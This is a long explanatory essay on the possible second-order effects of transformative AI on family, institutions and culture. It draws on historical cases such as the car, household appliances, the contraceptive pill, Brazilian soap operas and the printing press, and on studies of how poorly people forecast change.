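# How transformative AI could change culture, institutions, health, family and meaning

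## What are second-order effects, and what is transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. Much of the discussion about it concerns what the machines will be able to do, which jobs they will take over, and whether people can keep them under control. It is harder to predict how people would live together afterwards, in their families, schools, courts, workplaces and friendships, because that depends on how people respond as well as on what the machines do.

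A first-order effect of a technology is what people build or buy it to do, such as carrying passengers in the case of the car. A second-order effect is a change that results from how people and organisations respond to the first-order effect, such as the growth of suburbs that followed from the car. *Second-order consequences* (1969), by Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp, is an early book-length use of the phrase. It is a methodological essay on the impact of technology that came out of a committee on space efforts at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

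Second-order effects can lead to third-order effects, and so on. In *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, a lecture from the 1970s, the science-fiction writer and editor Frederik Pohl spoke of "second- and third-order derivatives" of existing trends. He imagined an analyst from the RAND Corporation, the American think tank, and a science-fiction writer at the Sermon on the Mount. With luck, the analyst might foresee St Peter's basilica and perhaps the Crusades, but only the writer would foresee the Inquisition, or Thursday night bingo at the local church. Numbering the steps is seldom useful, though, because later ones feed back into earlier ones, so "second-order" can refer to all effects beyond the first order.

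### The car as an example

A car takes its owner from door to door whenever they want. People first respond by commuting farther. Doubling travel speed roughly quadruples the area within half an hour of a workplace, so workers can keep the same job and live where land is cheaper.

Enough people did this to change the shape of cities. Mitchell Gordon's book *Sick Cities*, as American Heritage summarised it, holds that the car let millions of people live almost anywhere they liked instead of close to a rapid-transit station, and that this scattering nearly destroyed public transport. That decline in turn increases car ownership. When houses are far apart, too few passengers live near any one stop to pay for a frequent service, so households that would have been content with a tram have to buy a car.

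Cars also spend most of the day parked, and in a city centre they take up land that somebody wants for something else. Streetsblog's *The Windshield Perspective* (2008) quotes an older list of what Americans had come up with in response, none of which was a reason for buying a car. The list includes the parking lot, the parking meter, the underground garage, the one-way street, the motorcycle policeman and the traffic ticket. The quotation is evidently from Paul O'Neil's "The Last Traffic Jam", published in TIME in December 1947, in which O'Neil complained that traffic had still grown thicker every year.

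Shops also moved out of town, because shopkeepers who expected customers to drive needed large car parks, and land for them was cheapest there. Philip Ball's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* lists the edge-of-town retail park among the car's social consequences. The last and most surprising effect was on courtship. The car gave young couples a private place away from their parents, and the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no author who had foreseen the resulting "vast change in the courting and mating habits of Americans". He thought contraception merely confirmed the change. Garson O'Toole (2025) reprints the passage in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*.

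Some of these links are stronger than others. Cars indisputably caused parking meters. They also contributed to suburbs, but so did cheap mortgages and the highways that Congress and the state legislatures paid for. Heinlein's claim about courtship is a novelist's judgement, unsupported by measurement, and wages, schooling and the cinema were also changing young people's lives in those decades. Typically, the farther along the chain an effect lies, the more other causes have had time to contribute to it.

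Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, thought that the effects of an invention were harder to predict than the invention itself, and more important. In 1953, in an essay that was probably *Social Science Fiction*, he wrote that it was easy to predict the car in 1880, but "very hard to predict a traffic problem". In "Future? Tense!", which *Fantasy & Science Fiction*'s own index lists under June 1965, he wrote that the important prediction was "not the automobile, but the parking problem", and in general "not the action, in short, but the reaction". The parking problem is harder to foresee because, while an engineer can work out a car's speed from one car, the problem appears only when thousands of people own cars and want to stop in the same street.

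Pohl is often credited with a neater version of the remark, that a good science-fiction story should predict the traffic jam and not the automobile. He printed it in 1968 but credited it to "somebody". Ball takes this to be Asimov, which fits the dates. Asimov had observed that such predictions are difficult, but Pohl's version is that writers should make them anyway. O'Toole found that the editor Gardner Dozois took the idea further in 1972. Dozois said that most science fiction can predict the car and some can predict the drive-in cinema, but stories that predict how the drive-in would affect teenagers' sexual behaviour are "vanishingly rare".

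### Indirect, delayed and large

How direct an effect is, when it occurs and how large it is are independent of one another. People often blur them by using "second-order" loosely to mean "later", "less important" or sometimes "more important than anyone realises".

First-order effects are direct and second-order effects are indirect, but either kind can be fast or slow, large or small. Vaccinating a twelve-year-old girl against the virus that causes cervical cancer protects her from a disease she might have developed at forty-five. This effect is first-order, despite the delay, because preventing that cancer is the vaccine's purpose. When a navigation app sends drivers round a jam, a quiet side street can fill up within the hour, which is a second-order effect. Penicillin's direct effect was enormous, while church bingo is an extremely indirect effect that matters little. Some indirect effects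 are both slow and very large. According to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), advances in printing in the eighteenth century played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution because they let new ideas spread quickly.

AI's indirect effects can come quickly, as when it makes a school's homework worthless within a single term. Some other adjustments take a generation, and sociologists call the delay between a new technology and the matching change in laws, customs and institutions "cultural lag". Anyone who assumes that indirect effects always come late will expect AI to change the economy first and social life a generation later, and will see no need to hurry.

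Not all second-order effects are harmful. Farrell and colleagues point out that print eventually led to editors, peer review and libel law, and that markets led to deposit insurance and the American securities regulator. These are all responses to a technology, or to an institution that works like one. Farrell and colleagues add that people inside and outside the trades concerned had to push for these responses over long periods and then keep revising them.

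### Structural change

Suppose a family's income doubles. It moves to a larger house, buys a second car and flies abroad in the summer. But the father still earns the money, the mother runs the home, the children leave at eighteen, and the grandmother lives alone across town. In a second family, income has not changed, but the grandmother has moved in to look after the children, the mother has become the main earner, and the eldest son, at twenty-six, pays part of the rent.

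The first family is richer, but the second has changed in who depends on whom and who makes decisions. Structural change is this second kind of change, in a society's roles, rules and relationships rather than its tools or wealth. The Jetsons, the 1960s cartoon family, are like the first family with better machines. They have a flying car, but the father still goes out to work for an irritable boss.

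Wealth can also cause structural change. Pensions are one reason the grandmother could afford to live alone. The distinction depends on what changes, whatever the cause. It is also separate from the distinction between first- and second-order effects, since parking meters are a second-order effect of the car but don't change anyone's place in the family.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The definition of transformative AI at the beginning is based only on the AI's consequences, not on how it works or how clever it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by ability, as AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do.

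AI well short of AGI might transform society if enough people and organisations rebuilt their routines around it. AGI might also exist for years before society changed much, if hospitals, ministries and courts were slow to use it. Because "transformative" refers to the result, transformative AI by definition changes society a great deal. The open questions are which parts of social life change, in what direction, and how fast.

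Much of the disagreement about those questions is really disagreement about which of three scenarios will hold.

- Slow diffusion assumes that AI spreads over decades, held back by organisations, law and habit.
- Compressed progress assumes that AI brings many decades of scientific and technical advance within a few years.
- Full replacement assumes that AI and robots come to do almost all work better and more cheaply than people.

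Slow diffusion and compressed progress differ in pace, while full replacement describes an end state that either might lead to. A forecast that is sensible in one scenario can be absurd in another. For example, the forecast that workers will keep their bargaining power because employers need them may be true for a long time under slow diffusion, but it is false by assumption under full replacement.

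Compressed progress is the least familiar of the three. Its fullest statement is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, whose core argument rests on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When the paper appeared, the hardware available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the work that a given amount of hardware could do at a fixed level of ability was growing about tenfold. Multiplied together, these give a 25-fold yearly increase in the supply of AI labour. While AI does only a small share of all research, this increase barely changes the total. But if AI effort equalled human effort, with each counted as 1, the total would grow from 2 to about 26 in a year at the same rates, a thirteenfold rise.

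The paper's forecast allows for the difference between effort and progress. In it, mathematics and computer science speed up most, while fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, speed up less. Even so, the paper estimates a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

To convey what that would be like, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Some thirty former colonies become independent states and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Even this comparison understates the difficulty, because it speeds up people along with technology. People would still think, learn and talk at their old pace, and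 elections and court terms would keep their usual schedules. A better comparison, the paper suggests, is a century in which technology advanced as it did while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### AI in late 2026

AI has already reached a large part of the world's population. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's October 2025 report, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. This growth is consistent with the slow diffusion scenario, which is mainly about organisations. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital that wants to reassign its doctors' duties has to settle liability, training and pay first.

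AI's abilities have grown as fast. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. That was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. At the leading laboratories, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure applies to those with answers a tester can check. Much of what courts, teachers and parents do has no such answer, so the figure is better evidence of how fast AI is improving at technical work than at theirs.

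### The areas of life, and why takeover is a separate subject

The second-order effects of AI could reach nearly everything, but a few areas stand out. Schools, courts and employers judge people partly by the effort they put in, and AI is reducing the effort that many tasks take. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need them, and AI could reduce that need. Culture passes from person to person, but AI systems now also write, recommend and converse. Partnership, parenthood and friendship may change. The length of a healthy life may change too, which would affect whatever societies have built around its present length. Many people find purpose in work that others need from them, and AI might do that work instead.

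Fiction about AI mostly has another plot, in which the machines seize power or wipe humanity out. Farrell and colleagues suggest this plot is popular because people find it hard to think about large impersonal systems and so turn them into characters, as they do when they talk of what "the market" wants. They see chatbots as successors to characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. They also argue that large models are not agents and instead resemble print, markets and bureaucracies. The claim that models are not agents is less convincing now that models carry out day-long tasks by themselves. But the comparison with print and markets still holds, because a system that acts on its own can still change a society mainly through the ways people organise themselves around it.

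AI takeover is a serious risk, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats it as one. It belongs to a separate inquiry because it depends on different evidence, mainly about whether developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, and because extinction would leave no families or courts to study. The paper also argues that avoiding takeover would not let humanity leave every other problem to well-behaved AI. People will have to make some decisions before such AI exists, and others, such as an agreement to share power, are feasible only while no one has enough power to refuse. Someone who thinks takeover is very likely will reasonably put less weight on these other problems, but if it does not happen, people will still have to work out how to live with AI and with one another.

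## Why do imagined futures change the machines and keep the society?

*The Jetsons*, an American cartoon first broadcast in 1962, is set in 2062. A robot maid cleans the family's home, yet Jane Jetson is a housewife, and her husband George supports the family by working a few hours in an office. Matt Novak, who edits a blog about past visions of the future, observed in BackStory's *His Boy Elroy* that the show changes only technology. Later versions gave Jane a career. According to Chevez, in *What The Jetsons got right, and very wrong*, she is an environmental activist in the 1990 film and a scientist on the International Space Station in a 2017 comic. Many American women had careers by then, so the writers were updating the future to match the present.

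The historian Michael Bess calls this way of thinking the "Jetsons fallacy". Pacific Standard's *It's the Future, Jim, But Not As We Know It* describes his target as "single-variable visions of tomorrow", in which, Bess says, "technologies will evolve while we humans remain the same". He is mainly concerned with bodies and minds. He points out that in *Star Trek* the only people who routinely modify their bodies are the Borg, who are villains. In *A Historian's Take on the Future* (2015), he expected drugs, implants and genetic changes to alter people within decades, and asked what would happen to marriage and relations between generations if people stayed vigorous until 130 or 160. His dates may be wrong, but the question shows why changing only one variable isn't enough, since a promise to stay together until death means something different when death is more than a century away.

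The habit has several causes, and a lack of imagination is only one of them.

### Familiar characters and single changes

Comedy needs characters the audience recognises. The studio made *The Jetsons* as a futuristic version of its hit *The Flintstones*, which borrowed from a live-action sitcom, *The Honeymooners*. George Jetson's boss, Mr Spacely, closely resembles Fred Flintstone's, and viewers who have bosses need no explanation of him. When George complains that three-hour workdays are killing him, the joke works because viewers work longer and complain too. The show's tagline, which Sun-ha Hong quotes in Real Life's *Same Old*, promised "a way of life very much like our own". Bess accepts that most science fiction has to make money, so it aims "to beguile us and not freak us out". *The Jetsons* is therefore weak evidence of what its writers expected the future to be like.

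Changing one thing at a time can also be a sensible method, as long as people don't treat the result as a forecast. Someone who wants to know what flying cars would do will hold everything else fixed, as in an experiment. This also keeps the number of cases manageable. If ten features of a society could each either stay or change, there are ten possible societies with exactly one change and 1,013 with two or more, which is too many for anyone to work through.

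Engineers and journalists also make the mistake of changing the machines and keeping the society, even though they aren't writing comedy. Hong describes a 1992 newspaper story about the "Office of the 21st Century", in which a lift greets an office worker by name and shows her an email from her boss asking for her project analysis. The lift is new, but the engineers designing such systems already had bosses, email and project analyses at work.

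### Assumptions that nobody notices

An artist who draws a flying car has to decide what it looks like, but not whether wages, surnames or marriage still exist, so the artist keeps them by default.

One card in a set of French postcards from 1899, showing life in the year 2000, depicts a wheeled machine scrubbing a floor with a brush and soap while a uniformed maid holds the control rod. The artists foresaw something like a cleaning robot but assumed there would still be a servant to operate it, whereas many homes stopped having servants. Hong cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that household appliances often replaced paid help and left the housewife to do the work with a machine. By 1962 the housewife was the normal figure, and *The Jetsons* included one in its imagined future.

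Hong's explanation is more political: he thinks such pictures help companies sell new devices while making existing hierarchies look inevitable. That may be true of some product demonstrations. But the postcards have the same fault even though they never reached the exhibition they were meant for, and inattention is enough to explain it.

### How much people expect to change themselves

People may also underestimate change in society because they underestimate it in themselves. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported six studies of more than 19,000 adults. In the first, 7,519 people aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire. A random half then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years' time. The study compared the size of the changes, regardless of direction, that people predicted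 with those that people ten years older remembered. A thirty-year-old's prediction and a forty-year-old's memory, for example, both cover the decade from thirty to forty. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

The same gap appeared for values and for preferences, including favourite food and best friend. It also appeared in a study of 170 people's hypothetical spending. One group said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another said they would pay $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier play within the week.

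Most of the participants were women recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Jarrett (2013) at once raised a bigger worry in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, which is that the comparison relies on memory. People may predict their future change correctly but exaggerate how much they have changed in the past. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this against 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the Americans' two sets of scores agreed at 0.52. The French viewers remembered change equivalent to 0.51 and predicted change equivalent to 0.65. That suggests the predictions were at fault, although the comparison is between different people who answered different questionnaires.

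In another objection, reported by the journalist David Berreby, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg argued that someone can consistently expect to change a good deal while predicting no particular change. Suppose each of five favourites has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. "The same" is the best answer to each question, yet the chance that at least one will change is 83%. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking another 1,163 people only how much they would change overall, and they found the gap again. But Ellenberg's point also applies to imagined societies. It may be reasonable to guess that marriage, courts, schools and wages will each stay much as they are, even if it is unlikely that all four will.

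Later researchers followed the same people over time. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used a survey in which 2,390 Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions, about nine years apart, and predicted their future ratings. Only 36% expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the survey and concluded that the illusion was real, arguing that average ratings can hardly vary even while each person's rating keeps changing. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, confirming that people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced 0.97. They added that the direction of change matters, and that people in their thirties,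 forties and fifties had expected too much improvement. The two teams therefore agree that people underestimate change slightly on average, though most individuals don't.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) found a larger gap between predicted and actual change among 358 young adults over four months and a year, mainly because people did not foresee getting worse. In the year-long study, people whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points out of 100, but their scores dropped by an average of 12. Part of any such gap is noise, because people don't answer a questionnaire in exactly the same way twice. The pattern held on every measure except a ten-item personality test. When people retook the two personality tests after two weeks, their results were more consistent on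 that one.

The gap between remembered and expected personal change also varies by culture. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) found the usual gap among British students (1.75 against 1.05 on a seven-point scale) but almost none among Chinese students in Macau (1.20 against 1.17).

Quoidbach and colleagues suggested two causes. People may like who they are and not want to lose it, or they may find change hard to imagine and take that difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. The second cause would apply to societies as well as to oneself, and a recent result fits it better than the first. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change in people generally between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality as more stable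 than nearly everything else. Data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that personality changes about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. But none of these studies asked anyone to predict how a society would change, so they support the explanation only by analogy.

### Why other societies put readers off

Some writers do imagine a different society, but readers don't want to live in it. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky argues that utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, and much of what people enjoy, including humour and friendship, depends on some conflict. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life in detail, so everyone seems to live in one of those ways. They sound alien because they leave out many things that readers value in their own lives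 but could not list, so readers notice only that something is missing.

Karnofsky asked several hundred people to rate short descriptions of utopias, and no description averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The highest-rated one offered freedom and wealth without specifying what daily life would be like. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the same people would have rated a description of the present, which Karnofsky suspects would have horrified most people a thousand years ago. Still, they suggest that writers have trouble making a utopia detailed enough to picture without making it less appealing.

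Some fiction does change family, sex or property. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds and raises all children, and monogamy has disappeared. The community in B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* (1948) raises its children together and pays its members in points, which buy leisure. Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969) is set on a planet whose people have no fixed sex, so anyone can bear a child. Her later novel *The Dispossessed* (1974) depicts a society without private property.

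Writers can also avoid needing a familiar character by bringing in an outsider who finds the place as strange as the reader does. Huxley, Skinner and, in the first of her two novels, Le Guin all do this. In *The Dispossessed*, the traveller comes from the strange society and visits one more like ours. Writers can clearly imagine a different society. Whether such novels predict anything is a separate question, which later researchers have tried to settle by scoring writers' forecasts.

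### The same habit among economists

Many professional forecasters also assume that society will stay the same, though they have no audience to entertain. Jan Kulveit, who does research on AI risk, made this complaint about economists in a February 2026 essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. An economic model reduces a complicated world to a few numbers and equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right and that the harder task is choosing what to leave out. Economists make some of those choices so routinely that they no longer state them, and AGI could make those choices wrong.

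Standard economic models assume that all consumers are human. In these models firms seek profit, but the profit eventually reaches people, who spend it on things they want. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending would probably count as consumption too, and a growing economy might do little for people.

Models also tend to take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants, often without force or deceit, by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. The law therefore protects children from some kinds of influence, and adults might come to need similar protection.

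Property is another example. Economists usually assume that owners keep what they own. Kulveit points out that ownership is often a row in a database, backed by a state able and willing to use force. Assuming that property stays secure after AGI therefore also means assuming something about who governs.

Theories of competition require countable agents. An AI system can run as a thousand copies, which may later diverge or merge, and it is unclear whether these copies are a thousand competitors or one.

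Finally, economic models separate capital, which people own, from labour, which people do. That distinction fits a tractor, which cannot learn a new job or decide what to plant, but it may not fit AI, which might multiply like machinery and learn like a worker. Kulveit notes that the distinction has failed before, since it is unclear whether slaves in a slave economy count as labour or capital.

An argument can look sound and still rest on these assumptions. Economists often say that people will keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, since typing would take time away from surgery. But if the surgeon could start up another copy of herself for a few pence, the secretary could earn no more than that for the same work. The theory would still hold, and Kulveit argues that it is compatible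 with pay at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

He also gives an example in which a forecast leaves out ten questions, each of which could reverse its result, and its unstated answer to each is 60% likely to be right. All ten answers are then right in only about 0.6% of possible worlds (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006).

The 0.6% figure assumes that the ten assumptions are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that all were right or wrong together, the figure would be 60%. The true figure is probably in between, because several of Kulveit's assumptions depend on whether AI systems come to act on their own account. As an invented example, suppose slow diffusion and full replacement are equally likely, and each assumption has a 90% chance of holding under slow diffusion and a 30% chance under full replacement. Each assumption is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is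 now about 17%. But Kulveit also says that some economists' assumptions conflict with one another, which would push the figure below 0.6%.

A conclusion can be true even if some of the assumptions behind it are false, because two errors can cancel out and some errors make no difference. One reader of the essay objected that a model predicting a smaller share of income for human workers would still hold if some consumers turned out to be machines. The calculation is a good reason to state assumptions, but it does not show that any particular forecast is 99.4% likely to be wrong.

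### AGI with today's food law

People who campaign for farmed animals have had a similar argument. Some of them expect AGI to make cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, cheap and practical, but expect farm lobbies to keep it illegal, as they have in some places. The 2026 essay *The future will be weirder than that* calls this combination implausible. It argues that only two futures are plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence makes the world unrecognisable. An AGI that could solve the biology of cultivated meat could also run a campaign or draft a law better than people can, so there is no reason to expect the politics of 2026 to survive it.

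One respondent agreed that advocates underrate how strange things could get, but doubted that this should change much of what they fund. The author conceded that AGI may not come soon, that planning for a world without it has value, and that the future may be so unpredictable that ordinary campaigns with near-term benefits are the best choice. The author's objection was to forecasts in which AI revolutionises technology but leaves regulators unchanged.

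Old habits may also survive. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gives an 80% chance that transformative AI leads to cultivated meat and a 40% chance that, if it does, most meat production switches to it or something similar, or 32% overall. It argues that AI would make ordinary meat cheaper too. A rich person choosing between a year's ordinary meat for $10 and a year's cultivated meat for $10.25 will ignore the price and buy the one they prefer, and many people prefer food they think of as natural. The estimate assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist, but a commenter who works on AI safety replied that most people in that field don't expect biological humans to remain the main force in events.

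Much of this dispute is therefore about which scenario will hold. Under full replacement, today's food law would survive only if whoever held power wanted to keep it. Under slow diffusion, it could easily last for decades. Under compressed progress, cultivated meat might arrive within a few years while legislatures still met on their usual schedule, so the mixture that the essay rejects is quite plausible for that period. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Vaintrob and West suggest avoiding confusion by saying whether a plan is for a "normal" era or a "transformed" one.

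### When keeping the society is the better forecast

*The Jetsons* did predict one large social change, but got it wrong. George's very short working week reflected a common expectation at the time that automation would bring a life of leisure. Chevez notes that most people's hours have fallen only slightly since the 1960s. A forecaster who assumed that people would keep working full-time would have done better, but might also have wrongly assumed that married women like Jane would stay at home.

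Kulveit grants that assuming continuity mostly worked for earlier technologies. Technologists expected free access to most of human knowledge and instant communication with almost anyone to transform society, but economists who changed a few numbers in their models did reasonably well. He thinks AGI is different because earlier machines left people as the workers, consumers and owners in those models. His argument is strong if AI fully replaces people in those roles. If AI instead spreads slowly and behaves much like a normal technology, continuity remains a sensible first guess for any one institution.

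An economist's model can still work after a change that transforms family life. When a wife takes a paid job, labour and output rise in the model, but its equations stay the same. At home, the couple may have to renegotiate who cooks and who looks after the children, and her income may change whether either of them can afford to leave.

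## How have earlier technologies changed families, beliefs and politics?

About one American wife in twenty had a paid job in 1900, and about half had one by 1980. *Engines of Liberation* (2005), by Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, attributes much of this rise to household appliances. It cites a farm wife, timed in the 1940s, who took about four hours to do a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment. An electric iron saved her nearly three hours more. The three economists built a model in which households decide whether to buy appliances and whether the wife should take a job. When they fed in the falling price of appliances, the model reproduced more than half of the rise in wives' employment. Appliances could therefore have had an effect that large, but the estimate depends on how well the model describes real couples.

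The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *More Work for Mother* (1983). The new equipment replaced servants and eliminated chores that men and children had done, such as chopping wood and beating rugs, but it left cooking, cleaning and washing to the mother. Standards also rose. Families wanted clean clothes more often, and they began doing laundry at home that they used to send out. The extra washing could cancel out the time a machine saved on each load.

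Both accounts can be partly right. Appliances reduced the minimum time a household needed for housework, and a wife could use the time saved to take a job or keep a cleaner house, depending on what jobs paid and what her neighbours expected. But wages, schooling and office work were growing in the same decades, so comparing 1900 with 1980 cannot separate the effect of appliances from theirs. Natural experiments provide better evidence. In these, researchers compare people who got a technology early because of an accident of law or geography with similar people who got it later.

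### The pill, careers and marriage

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. By 1965, 41% of married women under thirty who used any contraception were taking it. Most young single women had to wait, because no state let a doctor prescribe the pill to an unmarried minor, usually anyone under 21, without her parents' consent. States began to relax these rules in the late 1960s, partly because the Vietnam War had strengthened the case for giving young people adult rights. California and Georgia were first, in 1968, and Mississippi followed in 1969. This order does not appear to match the strength of each state's women's movement.

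Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, used these differences in timing to compare female college graduates from different states. A law giving minors access to the pill lowered the share who married before 23 by about two percentage points, or three where they had access by 17. These reductions equal between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of the total fall in that share between women born in the 1940s and women born in the early 1950s.

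Careers changed even faster. The share of first-year law students who were women rose from 10% in 1970 to 36% in 1980. Goldin and Katz estimate that the pill could explain at least 1.2 percentage points of the 1.7-point rise between 1970 and 1990 in the share of college-educated women working as lawyers, doctors, dentists or vets. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on marriage because it comes from comparing women born in different years across the whole country. Other changes that affected the same women at the same time, such as the enforcement of anti-discrimination law, could account for some of the rise attributed to the pill.

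In their model, the pill could affect even women who never took it. A couple who postpone marriage while the woman trains for a career each gain *a*, the value of that career to the household, and each lose λ by waiting, partly because they go without sex. They wait if *a* is greater than λ. Suppose the pill cuts λ from 10 to 4. Women whose careers are worth more than 10 would have waited anyway, and now lose less by waiting. Those between 4 and 10 switch from early marriage to a career. Women below 4 still marry early, but some end up with worse husbands because men now find the career women more attractive. Goldin and Katz add that waiting becomes easier as more people do it, since a woman still single at 27 has more single men to choose from.

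But abortion became legal in the same years, in five states in 1970 and everywhere in 1973. In *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, Myers (2012) used statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports to check when young women gained access to the pill, and her dates differ from Goldin and Katz's in 27 states. Using her dates, and measuring separately whether minors could consent to an abortion, she found that the pill had little if any effect on how many women married or gave birth in their teens. Legal abortion cut the share marrying before 19 by 4.1 percentage points, or 5.5 where minors could consent. She argues that the pill made pregnancy less likely for each teenager who had sex, but more teenagers had sex, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. Her later paper, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), reaches the same conclusion.

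Whether the pill helped women's careers is less settled. Bailey, Hershbein and Miller found in *The Opt-In Revolution* that women who had access to it at a younger age earned 8% more an hour by age fifty. In *Power of the Pill?*, Deneault (2024) combined Myers's dates with newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and over time. The pill's apparent effect on finishing college was then no longer reliable, though she could not rule one out. The pill could have affected careers without affecting marriage. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* points out that a girl who expects to be able to decide when she has children may plan longer training, even if she ends up having them at the same age.

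We can therefore be fairly confident that control over childbearing delayed marriage, but abortion probably had a larger effect than the pill. In both cases the law mattered as much as the medicine. The pill had been on sale for eight years before the first states let unmarried minors get it without their parents' consent.

### Television in Brazil and India

Brazil's military government promoted television, and one network, Rede Globo, to unify the country. It wanted people to populate remote border regions and had no wish to reduce the birth rate. For a time, advertising contraceptives was illegal. Yet fertility fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, while most of the country began watching Globo's evening soap operas, or novelas. In 115 novelas broadcast from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21% had one. This was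 partly because a typical plot follows four or five families, and viewers could not keep track of all the characters if each family had six children.

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) uses the gradual spread of Globo's television signal to estimate its effect on births in Brazil. The signal reached 4 of the country's 3,659 districts in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Women who could receive it were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, which is 5% of the average. *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (Conversable Economist, 2012) quotes the paper's estimate that 1.6 more years of schooling for women would have about the same effect, and attributes about 7% of the whole decline in fertility to Globo.

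Globo reached richer districts first, and families there were already smaller. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked whether fertility was lower in districts even before the signal arrived, after accounting for wealth and other differences. It was not. The signal also had no effect on women aged 45 to 54, who had mostly finished having children. It did affect baby names. In districts with Globo, there was a 33% chance that the twenty most popular names for newborns included that of a leading character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere.

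La Ferrara and colleagues call their evidence that the novelas themselves reduced fertility only suggestive. A rival network that relied on Mexican and American programmes had no measurable effect, which suggests that viewers had to recognise their own country on screen. But the rival also had far fewer viewers, and Globo's signal carried news and advertisements as well as novelas.

In India the change was much quicker. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed villagers for three years while cable television was spreading. After it arrived, people were less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, and less likely to prefer sons. Women reported more autonomy, more girls went to school, and women had fewer births, mainly because they spaced them further apart. Some of these effects were as large as the gap between women whose education differed by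 about five years.

However, the sample was small, as only 21 of the 180 villages gained cable during the survey. The results on attitudes also depend on what villagers told interviewers, and those who had watched a lot of city television may have learned what educated people like to hear. The results on school enrolment and births are more convincing because they concern what people did.

### The printing press and the plough

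Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press. Together with cheaper paper and ink, printing cut the price of books by about 85%. Between 1517 and 1520 Martin Luther's publications sold over 300,000 copies, and reformers later spread their ideas in pamphlets of about eight pages, short enough to hide and simple enough to read aloud to people who could not read. Books were expensive to transport and there was no copyright, so printers usually reprinted a pamphlet instead of importing it. The reformers' pamphlets were therefore much cheaper in cities that had a press.

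*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) found that cities with a printing press by 1500 were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600, though there was no clear difference in 1530. These estimates allow for each city's size, whether it had a bishop or university, its distance from Luther's Wittenberg and other differences. Without those adjustments, cities with a press were, if anything, slightly less likely to convert. That comparison is misleading because printers went where their customers were, and one of the biggest was the Catholic Church, which ordered liturgical books, papal bulls and the indulgences that Luther attacked.

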